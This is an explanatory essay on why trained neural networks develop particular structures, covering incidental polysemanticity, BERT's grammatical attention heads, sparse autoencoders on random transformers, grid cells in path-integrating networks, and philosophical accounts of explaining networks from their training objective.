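Some neurons in trained image networks respond to unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) repeats an early example of a neuron that responds to two types of animal face and also to car bodies. Superposition explains such neurons by a shortage of dimensions, but Lecomte and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) that a network can have many of them even when it has at least one neuron for every feature. They call this incidental polysemanticity, and it is the closest known counterpart in a network to a spandrel.

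### How two features end up on one neuron

A preliminary report of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, describes a network much like the ReLU network of Elhage and colleagues. It has *n* features and *m* hidden neurons, with *m* at least as large as *n*, and no biases. Exactly one feature is active in each training example, with a value of 1. The main difference is a penalty on the size of the hidden activations. If *Wᵢ* is the list of weights that connect feature *i* to the neurons, the loss is

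*L* = Σᵢ [(1 − ‖*Wᵢ*‖²)² + Σⱼ ReLU(*Wᵢ* · *Wⱼ*)² + λ Σₖ |*Wᵢₖ*|],

where *j* runs over the other features and *k* over the neurons. The first term is the error in the active feature's own output. The second is the error in the other outputs, which should be zero, and the third is the penalty.

One good solution gives each feature its own neuron. Another puts two features on the same neuron, with a positive weight for one and a negative weight for the other. These two features interfere only when both are active, which never happens here. Each feature still has a single weight of the same size, so the penalty doesn't change either. The two solutions have exactly the same loss, so deriving the solution that minimizes loss cannot explain why a network has one and not the other.

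To explain it, we have to follow the training. If we ignore the other features and choose convenient units, a positive weight *w* of feature *i* changes at the rate

(1 − ‖*Wᵢ*‖²)*w* − λ.

The first part is proportional to the weight, while the second is the same for every weight. Weights above λ/(1 − ‖*Wᵢ*‖²) therefore grow, and weights below it shrink. Suppose a feature has two weights left, 0.75 and 0.6, and λ is 0.05. The threshold is about 0.65, so the larger weight grows, eventually settling at about 0.97, and the smaller one shrinks to zero. Only one neuron still represents the feature, usually the one that happened to start with the largest weight.

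Two features can have their largest starting weights on the same neuron. If these weights have opposite signs, the features do not interfere and both stay on that neuron. If they have the same sign, each feature produces a false output for the other, and one or both weights quickly fall to zero. A feature that loses its weight there has to use a different neuron.

Few engineers penalise activations in this way, but Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can also produce incidental polysemanticity. Bricken, Schaeffer and colleagues suggest why in *Emergence of Sparse Representations from Noise*. They found that training with noise has the same effect as adding three terms to the loss, which together make neurons fire rarely and specialise.

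### Counting the collisions

The chance that two given features start with their largest weights on the same neuron is 1/*m*. There are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of features, so the expected number of these collisions is *n*(*n* − 1)/(2*m*). Half of them have opposite signs, which leaves about

*n*²/(4*m*)

shared neurons. The table gives the numbers for 256 features, which form 32,640 pairs.

| Neurons | Expected collisions | Expected shared neurons |
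|---|---|---|
| 256 | 128 | 64 |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 |
| 16,384 | 2 | 1 |

The researchers trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The number of polysemantic neurons was proportional to *n*²/*m*, as predicted, and the predicted factor of one quarter was fairly accurate. In the smallest network, 64 neurons would hold two features each, 128 would hold one each, and 64 would hold none. The network could have avoided all the sharing by using the empty neurons.

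The formula is an estimate, because the researchers could not prove how the penalty and the interference act together. It also predicts only how many neurons are shared, not which features share them, which depends on the random start. The comparison with the spandrels is loose in this respect, because every dome on rounded arches has them, but in a network with 1,024 neurons a given pair of features would share a neuron in only about 1 of 2,048 training runs.

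A reader of the preliminary report objected that the result probably depends on the training data, in which no two features are ever active together. If features were active together, those with opposite weights on the same neuron would interfere, and a network that gave each its own neuron would have a lower loss. The reader predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features were active together often enough and training lasted long enough. The researchers agreed that this needed testing, but replied that most unrelated features seldom occur together in practice.

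More training might not separate two features that already share a neuron. One feature would have to develop a weight on an unused neuron. While that weight is tiny, it reduces the error only in proportion to its square but increases the penalty in proportion to its size, so gradient descent would push it back to zero. If features that occur together end up on separate neurons, they probably separate early, while each still has weights on several neurons. Any pair that had not separated by then would be stuck in a suboptimal state, and the sharing would be a small defect instead of a harmless by-product.

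### Telling the causes apart

A neuron can also respond to several features when the layer has enough dimensions and no collision has occurred. For example, two features in a layer with two neurons might have the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, but the features do not interfere because their directions are at right angles. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by how much feature directions overlap and how well a decoder can recover each feature, not by what single neurons respond to.

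Changing the width of the layer would help distinguish a shortage of dimensions from chance collisions. If a shortage is the cause, sharing should stop once there are as many neurons as features. If collisions are the cause, the number of shared neurons should only halve each time the width doubles. With 256 features, the expected number falls to one only when the layer has 64 times as many neurons as features. The two patterns could be hard to tell apart in a large language model, because nobody knows how many features it has and a wider model may learn more of them.

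A second test is to remove the penalty or the noise. In the toy network, each feature then spreads over many neurons. This would raise the count of polysemantic neurons, so a researcher should measure the angles between feature directions instead. With enough neurons, no two directions in the best solutions are closer than 90 degrees, but with far too few neurons, some have to be.

Retraining from other random starts would show whether the same features share a neuron each time. Chance collisions should produce different pairs in each run, but so could a shortage of dimensions, because equally important features are interchangeable. Only recurring pairs would therefore be informative. *Signal in the Noise* reports that two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, share some patterns of interference between unrelated features. Purely random collisions would not produce this, although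 similar training text might.

*Incidental polysemanticity* also suggests repairing a shared neuron by duplicating it, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and continuing training. The hope is that each copy will keep a different feature. In the toy network, the two features do not affect each other, so each would settle on one of the copies independently, and the repair should work about half the time.

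Researchers have measured polysemanticity in larger models, but mostly in ways that don't establish its cause. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) selected the 30 per cent of neurons in GPT-2 that responded most strongly to each class of text in a dataset. For film reviews in two classes, the two sets overlapped by more than 60 per cent. Random sets of that size would overlap by about 30 per cent, so the overlap is greater than chance, but neurons that respond to both classes may be responding to what all film reviews have in common. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out another confound, which is that the texts that activate a neuron may contain the same word in different senses. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money may represent only the word.

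According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), experiments by Gurnee and others found many features in superposition in the early layers of language models and neurons dedicated to single high-level features in the middle layers. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* estimates how many features a layer effectively represents. Neither result shows what share of polysemantic neurons a network could have avoided, and *What Causes Polysemanticity?* ends with a call for research on that question.

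### Stories about finished models

The preliminary report also discusses whether the final weights alone are enough to tell the two causes apart. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, thinks researchers rely too much on finished models in general. In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), she compares many of their explanations to just-so stories such as "How the Leopard Got His Spots". In these explanations, a researcher finds a pattern in a trained network, thinks of a use for it and concludes that the network needs it.

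This is close to Gould and Lewontin's complaint, and Saphra's alternatives also come from biology. A structure may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, if it was useful early in training but no longer is. It may be a prerequisite for a later structure, as light sensing was for complex eyes. It may compete with another structure, as an animal with a keen sense of smell may come to rely less on sight. Or it may be a side effect that never had a use. She proposes repeating any analysis on copies of the model saved during training.

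In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, one of her examples is that image classifiers often develop neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, performance improved, which suggests that the classifiers did not need them. She also doubts that switching off a neuron in a finished model shows whether the network needed it. Other parts of the network may have adapted to a vestigial neuron, so that removing it does damage even though the network could have worked equally well if the neuron had never formed.

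In *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, Saphra gives an example of better evidence. The tawny-flanked prinia is an African bird whose eggs have markings unique to each female. European scientists assumed that the markings were camouflage. The naturalist Charles Swynnerton proposed instead that they help a female recognise her own eggs, because the cuckoo finch lays its eggs in prinia nests. Later evidence supported him. Birds that parasites like the cuckoo finch favour have more individual markings than other birds, and markings are more elaborate on continents where parasitism has a longer history. When a host species colonises an island without parasites, its markings become simpler over the generations.

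The camouflage story failed because its supporters considered only one use for the markings. Swynnerton's explanation is just as adaptive, so this example does not count against optimality explanations in general. But the island birds provide evidence that a calculation of the best egg pattern could not, because the trait changed in their population after the supposed cause disappeared.

### Suppressing a structure during training

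Saphra and her collaborators looked for similar evidence for a structure in BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words. Some of its attention heads specialise in grammatical relations. In "the bird builds nests", one head may connect "builds" with its subject and another with its object. Earlier researchers had found these heads in finished models and shown that removing them did more damage than removing other heads. But across 25 separately trained models, those with more of this structure were not noticeably better at predicting words or at grammar. The heads might therefore have been spandrels or vestiges.

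In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT from three random starts and tracked it throughout training. The specialised heads appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, while the loss was falling steeply. Soon afterwards, the model improved abruptly on a grammar test that requires it to score the acceptable sentence in a pair higher than the unacceptable one.

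That order could be a coincidence, so the researchers also added a loss term that penalised or rewarded attention between grammatically connected words. The next table gives their results after 100,000 steps.

| Training | Loss | Grammar test |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Structure rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Structure penalised throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Structure penalised for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

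When the penalty was on throughout training, neither the heads nor the sudden improvement in grammar appeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for complex grammar, but the figures support a slightly weaker claim. The model without the structure kept about 70 per cent of the normal model's advantage over guessing, which would score 50 per cent, and the researchers accept that it represented some of the grammar in other ways. The penalty also discourages the model from using grammatically related words at all, which could lower the score even if specialised heads were unimportant.

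The runs with temporary penalties avoid that second problem, because the penalty was off for the rest of training. A penalty for 3,000 steps made the heads appear sooner and more strongly. It also slightly lowered the final loss, though this gain was no longer significant after longer training. When the penalty lasted much longer, the sudden appearance of the heads never happened, and the model predicted words worse than normal. In models with a permanent penalty, the loss had an earlier sudden drop at about 6,000 steps, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a competing strategy. Models did worst when the penalty ended during that drop.

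On this evidence, the heads are a prerequisite for some of the model's grammar and also compete with another useful strategy, so they are probably not spandrels. But it would be hard to find an equilibrium explanation that covers all these conditions, because the structure re-formed after a short disturbance but not after a long one, even though the data and the later objective were the same. An explanation of why a finished BERT has these heads therefore has to include the fact that nothing blocked them early in training.

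*The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* suggests that this structure did not correlate with performance across the 25 models because normally trained models may differ too little in it for any effect to show. Researchers relying on the correlation alone would have dismissed a structure that the experiment showed to matter.

### The same test on random networks

Saphra's side effects raise the question of how much structure an untrained network would appear to have. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this for sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding features in language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large set of units, called latents, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to one feature.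 To check, they have a language model describe what activates a latent, then measure how well the description predicts which words in other texts activate it.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used the trained models, the same models before any training, and copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they also gave the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, so that the same word produced a different input each time it appeared.

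For the largest model, descriptions of latents from the random networks scored about as well as those from the trained network, while the control scored close to chance. The autoencoders also often rebuilt the activations of random and trained networks with similar accuracy. Among the smallest models, the random networks did noticeably worse, which agrees with earlier work on a one-layer network.

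The likely reason is that a random network still passes on much of its input's structure. Each word always enters as the same list of numbers, and most words are rare, so an autoencoder can find latents that respond to single words. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different words. In the trained models the spread increased from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract features. In the random networks it was usually lower and did not grow this way.

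A high score for a description is therefore poor evidence that training produced the feature, and even poorer evidence that the feature helps reduce the loss. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions could barely move from their random starting values scored almost as well on several measures as fully trained ones. Neither finding means that trained models lack learned features, since the spread over words did separate trained models from random ones. In an earlier study, autoencoders also recovered much more meaningful structure from networks trained on chess games than from random networks.

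Results that do not depend on these scores are unaffected. In the toy models, the researchers knew the features in advance. Nanda and colleagues tested the frequencies in modular addition by removing them and measuring the loss. A random network cannot serve as a baseline for the removal test, because it already performs its task too badly for removing a part to do damage.

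## Grid cells in networks trained to navigate

Neuroscientists also train networks in order to explain brains. They argue that if a network trained on some task develops a structure that animals also have, the demands of that task may be why animals have it. The best-known attempt concerns grid cells.

A grid cell is a neuron that fires whenever an animal reaches one of many evenly spaced points on the floor. The points form a lattice of equilateral triangles, so each has six nearest neighbours, and researchers call the pattern hexagonal. Grid cells lie in the medial entorhinal cortex, which sends signals to the hippocampus. Place cells in the hippocampus each fire at only one or a few locations. Grid cells come in groups called modules. Cells in the same module have the same spacing, which grows by a factor of about 1.4 from one module to the next.

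Many neuroscientists think this region performs path integration, keeping track of an animal's position by adding up its movements. Theorists had already built model circuits that path integrate using hexagonal patterns, but they chose the connections to produce hexagons, so the models could not show why a brain would use them. Training seemed to avoid this problem. In *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks* (2018), Cueva and Wei reported grid-like units in networks trained to work out their position from their velocity, though the grids were square. That year, Andrea Banino and colleagues reported in *Nature* that grid-like patterns appear in a generic network trained to path integrate. If they do, path integration might explain why brains have grid cells.

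### From position targets to hexagons

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, in *A unified theory for the origin of grid cells* (2019), asked why such networks develop grids, and why the grids are sometimes square and sometimes hexagonal. They simulated an animal wandering in a square box 2.2 metres wide. At each step, the network received the animal's velocity and had to output the activity of a set of simulated place cells.

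Their theory covers the last stage of this task, from the hidden units to the place cells. Let *P* be a table of place-cell activity, with a row for each location and a column for each cell. Let *G* be the same kind of table for the hidden units, and *W* the weights that turn hidden activity into place-cell activity. The network has to make

‖*P* − *GW*‖²

small. Once *W* is the best choice for a given *G*, the remaining problem is to find hidden patterns that capture as much as possible of the variation in *P*. The answer depends only on *PPᵀ*, which measures how similar the place-cell activity is at any two locations.

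If the place cells cover the floor evenly, this similarity depends only on the distance between the two locations. The best patterns are then plane waves, which are parallel stripes of high and low activity across the floor. How much a wave captures depends on the spacing of its stripes but not on their direction, so all waves with the best spacing are equally good, as is any mixture of them.

The best spacing depends on the shape of the place-cell targets. If each target is a broad Gaussian, or bell curve, the best stripes are about as wide as the box allows. Only stripes parallel to the walls fit, and adding the two sets gives a square grid. If each target has a centre-surround shape, with a peak surrounded by a ring of inhibition, the best stripes are narrower and fit in many directions, and training produces irregular mixtures of them.

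Hexagons also require a constraint that hidden activity cannot be negative. Sorscher and colleagues proved that a weak penalty on negative activity favours three waves of equal strength whose directions are 120 degrees apart. We can see why by comparing simple patterns with the same average squared activity.

| Pattern | Lowest activity | Highest activity |
|---|---|---|
| One wave | −1.41 | 1.41 |
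| Two waves at right angles (square grid) | −2.00 | 2.00 |
| Three waves 120 degrees apart (hexagonal grid) | −1.22 | 2.45 |

The hexagonal pattern has tall peaks and shallow dips, so it violates the constraint least. As in the linear networks, many solutions have the same error, and an added penalty determines which one the network learns.

Sorscher and colleagues tested this on three kinds of network. One was a single-layer network that received place-cell activity directly and did not have to integrate movement. All three developed hexagonal grids when the targets were centre-surround and activity was non-negative.

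### Eleven thousand networks

Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete, in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022), asked how often networks trained to path integrate develop grid cells. They trained more than 11,000 networks, varying the network type, training method, position targets and random initialization. They concentrated on settings close to those that had produced grid cells before, which should have made grid cells more common.

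A network counted as successful at the task if its position error was below 10 centimetres, and as possibly having grid cells if at least one hidden unit scored above 0.8 on a standard measure of sixfold symmetry. Most of the networks learned the task, but few had even one such unit.

Whether grids appeared depended on the position targets the networks were trained to output. Networks trained on plain coordinates or Gaussian targets located the animal accurately without grids. Grids appeared with a centre-surround target called a difference of softmaxes. Earlier papers had described their targets as one Gaussian minus a wider one of equal height, but their code used the difference of softmaxes. When Schaeffer and colleagues trained networks on the target those papers described, no grids appeared.

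The theory can explain this. In two dimensions, a Gaussian twice as wide as another of the same height has four times the total. Subtracting the wider one (the surround) from the narrower one (the centre) therefore leaves far more inhibition than excitation, which makes uniform activity the strongest component of the target, rather than a wave. A softmax scales each curve to the same total, so the totals cancel and a wave becomes strongest. With these relative widths, the hexagonal grid that fits best has a spacing of about 7.5 times the centre's standard deviation. A standard deviation of 12 centimetres gives a spacing of about 90 centimetres, before any adjustment for the walls.

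The researcher therefore sets the spacing by choosing the width of the targets. In the experiments, the spacing rose with the width, and almost every network had only one module. The networks did not reproduce the brain's several modules or the ratio of 1.4 between their spacings.

Schaeffer and colleagues also made the targets more like real place cells, which vary in width and often fire in several places. The networks located the animal just as accurately, but the grids disappeared.

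The theory predicts grids only when the relative heights of the two Gaussians fall within a narrow range, but training often failed to produce them even there. No grids appeared outside the range, as predicted, and most networks within it scored no better than smoothed random noise. In a closer search of the range, one of 1,086 runs scored higher than networks trained on the difference of softmaxes, but two more runs with the same settings and different random starts scored poorly. The theory gives the best hidden patterns for a fixed set of targets, but it does not show that a recurrent network will reach them by gradient descent.

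### The reply

Sorscher, Mel and colleagues (2022) replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that these results agree with their theory, because hexagonal grids appear robustly where the theory predicts them and do not appear elsewhere.

This is partly fair. Their 2019 paper had reported that the patterns depend sensitively on the shape of the targets, and shown square and irregular grids as well as hexagonal ones. But the highlights of *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells* (Sorscher, Mel and colleagues, 2023) give a simpler account, crediting the grids to path integration and non-negative firing without mentioning the targets. A short summary on the same page does call centre-surround outputs essential.

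Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators*, then disputed several details, including whether Gaussian targets can produce lattices. Sorscher and colleagues had released code in which Gaussian targets produced square lattices. Schaeffer and colleagues found that this code used a more elaborate network with heavy dropout, and that the lattices vanished when they reduced the dropout or changed the step size, although the networks still path integrated well.

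They also disagreed about the width of the difference-of-softmaxes targets. Schaeffer and colleagues say the reply showed that grids persist when the width varies between 11 and 13 centimetres. They tested widths from 8 to 20 centimetres and found that modest changes could remove the grids, even in networks as large as those in the reply. Both findings can be true, so the disagreement is mainly about how wide a range an explanation should cover. A 2-centimetre range is too narrow for an equilibrium explanation of the brain's grid cells, because real place fields vary far more than that.

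The third dispute is about whether non-negative activity favours hexagonal grids over square ones, as the theory predicts. Schaeffer and colleagues found both kinds of grid in the same networks, and requiring activity to be non-negative raised the scores for square symmetry more than those for hexagonal symmetry. They trained their networks for 20 times as long as Sorscher and colleagues did, so stopping too early probably doesn't explain the result.

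### Was the explanation fitted afterwards?

Schaeffer and colleagues think researchers tried different targets and losses until the results resembled grid cells. They doubt that anyone would have predicted grid cells from these networks without already knowing about them. Their criticism resembles Gould and Lewontin's complaint about adaptive stories, although here the assumptions are in published code, so critics can change one and retrain the network.

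As with the dung flies, the remedy is to look for separate evidence of each added constraint. Non-negative activity is easy to justify, because a neuron cannot fire fewer than zero times per second. The centre-surround targets are harder to defend. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells*, compared recordings from place cells with two of the theory's assumptions: that the similarity of place-cell activity depends only on distance, and that each cell has an inhibitory surround. They found evidence against both. Place cells, for example, are more common near walls, landmarks and rewards.

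Aran Nayebi and colleagues also had apparent success using the activity of path-integrating networks to predict recordings from the entorhinal cortex of mice. The predictions were nearly as good as those made from another mouse's recordings. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that networks whose activity varied in more dimensions predicted better, and a regression with more varied inputs can fit almost anything more closely. They called their evidence preliminary, but it agrees with Braun and colleagues' finding that accurate prediction does not show that two networks compute the same function.

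The hand-designed circuits have a better record here. They predicted that pairs of grid cells would keep the same relationship in new surroundings and during sleep, and experiments confirmed this. Fiete helped develop these circuits, so she has a stake in the comparison, but the predictions came before the evidence.

### Harder tasks and fewer solutions

A failure with grid cells need not discredit the whole approach. Cao and Yamins (2021) defend it on general grounds in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. They argue that we can explain why a brain area has some structure by showing that its task rules out most other structures.

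Cao and Yamins's main example is the chain of visual areas that primates use to recognise objects. Networks trained only to recognise objects in pictures develop layers that predict recordings from these areas. They argue that this would be an extraordinary coincidence if the task and the general design of the network were completely wrong.

They imagine every possible setting of a network as a point on a landscape, where height is how well the network performs. If the landscape has one peak, any system that performs well must resemble the one at the top, whatever path it took. If it has many distant peaks, the structure we observe is mostly an accident of history. According to their contravariance principle, harder tasks leave fewer solutions for a network of a given size, so any two solutions are more likely to be alike.

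Schaeffer and colleagues accept much of this reasoning. They conclude that path integration doesn't constrain networks enough to produce grid cells, and suggest adding other demands, such as representing a very large number of positions and correcting errors. They expect hard tasks to make brains and networks represent the same general information, but not usually to make single neurons respond in the same way.

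The principle needs a measure of difficulty that does not depend on the outcome. Otherwise, whenever networks failed to resemble brains, its defenders could say the task had been too easy. Yamins and Nayebi, who had both signed the reply about grid cells, supply such a measure in *Contravariance Theory* (2026). They define the difficulty of a task for a layer as the smallest number of units the layer must use to bring the loss below a chosen level. A ReLU unit counts as used if some inputs push it above zero and others push it below, and the next layer gives its output nonzero weight.

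They also distinguish two kinds of similarity. Two layers are weakly aligned if a linear map, plus a constant, turns the activations of one into those of the other. They are strongly aligned if individual units match one to one, apart from scale. Their first theorem takes two networks of similar design whose activations are weakly aligned at two successive layers. If the task requires at least *m* used units in the earlier layer, and that layer has *d* units in the first network, at least a fraction

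*m*/*d*

of those units must match individual units in the other network.

The proof relies on the fact that a ReLU's output bends where its input is zero. Suppose one network has hidden values *z*₁ and *z*₂, and another has the same values rotated by 45 degrees, (*z*₁ + *z*₂)/√2 and (*z*₁ − *z*₂)/√2. Before the ReLU, each pair is a linear function of the other. If we hold *z*₂ at 1 and vary *z*₁, the first network's output after the ReLU bends at *z*₁ = 0, while the second's bends at −1 and 1. No weighted sum of the second network's outputs bends at 0, so the two networks are no longer weakly aligned.

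The zippering theorems, a second set of results, require less initial agreement. For minimal solutions to a sufficiently hard task, weak alignment at the last layer spreads back through all the earlier ones. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions, since real networks never align exactly. They conclude that convergence between brains and networks is "probably inevitable".

That conclusion goes well beyond the theorems. The guarantee is strong only for networks with few spare units. If a task needs 80 units, at least 80 per cent of a 100-unit layer must match, but only 8 per cent of a 1,000-unit layer. Trained networks usually have spare units, and the theorems do not show that gradient descent finds a minimal solution.

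The theorems also assume some alignment at the start, which solving the same task does not guarantee. For example, some of the transformers that learned modular addition had no frequencies in common. Waves of different frequencies are not linear functions of one another, so the scores of two such networks are not weakly aligned even at the last layer.

### Comparing whole patterns across the brain

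In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues (2026) tested how closely existing networks match the human visual system. They compared 47 trained image and video models with brain scans of ten people who had watched more than 1,000 three-second clips. The models differed in design, training data and objective.

Very different models matched a given brain region about equally well by the usual measures. With linear regression, the best models predicted brain activity at least as well as another person's brain did. We therefore cannot tell from such scores which objective the brain shares.

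Höfling and colleagues then introduced a stricter test. They compared one person's activity in a region, such as the first visual area, with another person's activity in that region and every other visual region. The resulting list of scores is the region's alignment pattern. A good model of the first visual area should have a similar pattern, with lower scores for later areas because their responses are more complex.

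The patterns were very similar from person to person, but no model matched the brains as closely as the brains matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 models, which learn by predicting missing parts of videos, had the highest overall scores on the usual measures, but their patterns matched those of most brain regions poorly.

Höfling and colleagues suggest that brains and models may share general features suited to the statistics of natural scenes but use them differently for particular tasks. They also cite recent work by Drew Linsley and colleagues in which better performance no longer made models more like brains. A simple reading of the contravariance principle predicts the opposite.

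This result does not contradict Yamins and Nayebi's theorems, because nobody has shown that these models are minimal or that they solve the brain's own task. Brain scans average over many neurons, so they cannot be used to test whether single units match. A more direct test would keep the network's design fixed, make the task harder in measured steps, and check whether separately trained networks become more alike and whether their alignment patterns move closer to the brain's.

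### Similar results from different causes

Even a perfect match would not show that a brain and a network have their structure for the same reason. A brain's structure comes from natural selection, growth and experience, while these networks are shaped by gradient descent on targets that a researcher chose. Sorscher and colleagues (2023) say that their training procedure is not meant to show how grid cells develop in the brain.

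A defender of the contravariance principle can reply that if a task has only one good solution, the route to it does not matter. Every equilibrium explanation relies on this reasoning, and it would be sound here if the brain faced the same task as the network under similar constraints. But the resemblance between them cannot establish that it does, because different objectives can have the same best solution. One objective can also have several solutions, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a brain may settle on one because of its energy use or its evolutionary history, while training leads a network to another.

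In Sorscher and colleagues' own experiments, different tasks produced the same result. Their single-layer network developed hexagonal grids without receiving any information about movement. Someone who saw only its finished units could easily mistake it for a network that had learned to path integrate.

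## Does deriving a structure from the objective explain the network?

Suppose a theorist proves that a structure minimises the training objective, and trained networks turn out to have it. The proof might explain the structure causally, or explain it without citing any causes. It might instead only predict the structure, or explain it only when combined with the history of training. Each of these views has support in the network cases, and much of the disagreement arises because people are asking different questions about the same network.

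### A mathematical explanation without causes

Rice holds that the trade-offs behind animal traits explain those traits without causing them. This view seems even more natural for a network, because a network is a mathematical function. Buijsman argues in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics* that when we ask about a network, we aren't trying to understand the physical events on a computer chip. On this view, a network is an abstract object because it could run on any suitable machine, and abstract objects have no causes. Buijsman therefore compares explanations of networks to explanations within mathematics.

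One kind is the explanation by constraint, which shows that something could not have been otherwise. A mother cannot divide 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any. Buijsman gives an example from fairness in machine learning. Suppose a classifier flags 80 per cent of the people who carry a disease and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the people who don't, and these rates are the same in two groups. If half of one group are carriers, it flags 45 per cent of that group. If a tenth of the other group are carriers, it flags 17 per cent. Whatever the training method, equal error rates lead to unequal rates of flagging unless the groups have the same share of carriers or the classifier is no better than chance.

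The superposition argument includes a constraint of the same kind. Three features cannot all lie at right angles to one another in two hidden dimensions, whatever the data, the loss or the starting weights. A record of the training would add nothing to that explanation. But a network can still drop one feature or let some of them overlap, and which of these happens depends on the data and the training.

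Mathematical derivations also have the flagpole problem, because many of them can be reversed. In the two-feature network without a bias, we can derive the features' opposite directions from how seldom they are active. If we know that a network has reached its optimum, we can also infer from its opposite directions that the features are not active most of the time. But the opposite directions don't explain why the features are rare. Buijsman's solution is that training has an order. The data must exist before the training procedure can use them, and the weights must exist before the network can produce an output. This order gives the explanation the right direction, but it comes from the causal steps on a real computer, which the account was supposed to leave out. Constraints like the one on the strawberries have no such order, and Buijsman accepts that the direction of those explanations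 must come from something else.

Grimsley, in *Causal and Non-Causal Explanations of Artificial Intelligence*, finds non-causal accounts of deep networks more promising than causal ones but thinks none has succeeded yet. A standard example of a mathematical explanation is why nobody could take a walk through Königsberg that crossed each of its seven bridges exactly once. Such a walk is possible only if at most two parts of the city have an odd number of bridges, and in Königsberg all four did. The mathematics here plainly describes the city, but Grimsley objects that the arithmetic of a network that can tell strawberries from bananas doesn't show how its numbers relate to the fruit.

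This objection is weak against the toy models, because the researchers chose the features and how often each would be active. It is more serious for language models, because a proof about features in general does not establish which properties of a text a model represents.

### A causal explanation of what training produces

Although Buijsman avoids the word "cause", the rest of the account is close to interventionism. What a network learns depends on its training data, its training method and its starting weights, so different choices could have produced a different network. Buijsman argues that a change to the training set can meet all of Woodward's conditions for an intervention, apart from their use of the word "cause". For example, some face recognition systems were much less accurate for people with dark skin, and the gap shrank considerably when developers added more of their faces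 to the training data. Someone who regards a network as a running program can call this cause and effect, and someone who regards it as an abstract function can call it dependence, but the choice of word would not change the result of any experiment.

Several loss-optimal derivations pass the interventionist test. When Elhage and colleagues made the features rarer, their networks began to store overlapping features, as the calculation predicted. When Schaeffer and colleagues widened the place-cell targets, the grid spacing increased. Rice doubted that anyone could change one trade-off in a living population without disturbing others, but a programmer can change one number in the training code and keep everything else the same, including the random starting weights.

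Grimsley thinks causal accounts fail for deep networks because their units are too interconnected for anyone to change one in isolation. Some researchers had used attention weights to explain a network's decisions. In one experiment, the attention weights of a network rating film reviews emphasised words such as "waste". Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace found that they could shift the emphasis to words such as "was" without changing the rating. Grimsley agrees that attention weights do not explain the rating but argues that similar interventions on the rest of the network are impossible.

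Researchers can set any activation to any value while leaving the weights alone, and Nanda and colleagues removed single frequencies from a transformer this way. Choosing a meaningful change is difficult, however, because one unit in a large network may have several roles. This difficulty doesn't affect a loss-optimal derivation, which is about changes to the training conditions, and researchers can make those without isolating a unit.

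A bigger problem for the causal view is that the derivation describes how the *optimum* depends on the conditions, while an experiment measures how the *trained network* depends on them. In the two-feature network without a bias, lowering the probability that each feature is active from 0.9 to 0.1 changes the best arrangement from a shared direction to opposite directions. But when the two weights start with the same sign, the trained network gives the features a shared direction at both probabilities. For those runs, the derivation is right about the optimum but wrong about how the change affects the trained network. It provides a causal explanation only where training still reaches the optimum as the conditions change.

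### A prediction without a mechanism

Philosophers who favour mechanisms would object that the proof never describes how anything happens. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a definition that makes this objection precise. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs, and they require its explanations to meet four conditions:

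- They are about the network itself, not the larger product that contains it.
- They refer to real things in the network and not to convenient fictions.
- They follow a continuous chain from cause to effect.
- Evidence could show them to be false.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi contrast these with "telic" explanations, which cite a purpose, as in "the heart is for pumping blood". A derivation from the training objective looks telic, since it shows what a structure is good for and omits the chain of events that produced it. They also think the account in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* fails the second condition, because it relies on a hypothesised measure of efficiency.

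They also require an explanation to match the network's activations at every layer, because two networks can give the same outputs for different reasons. For example, Braun and colleagues made a network's hidden activations form a picture of elephants without changing the labels it predicted. A proof about the outputs alone would not have shown this change.

But the definition is meant to separate one field from its neighbours, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that other kinds of interpretability can be useful too. They also want explanations at what the neuroscientist David Marr called the computational level, which covers the goal of a computation and why the computation suits it, and a loss-optimal derivation addresses both.

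Some derivations also end with a description of parts and operations. That description is a hypothesis about the network's mechanism, although the proof itself is not a mechanism. Morwani and colleagues, for example, derived what each neuron should do in a network with the largest possible margin. A researcher can compare their description with a trained network one neuron at a time.

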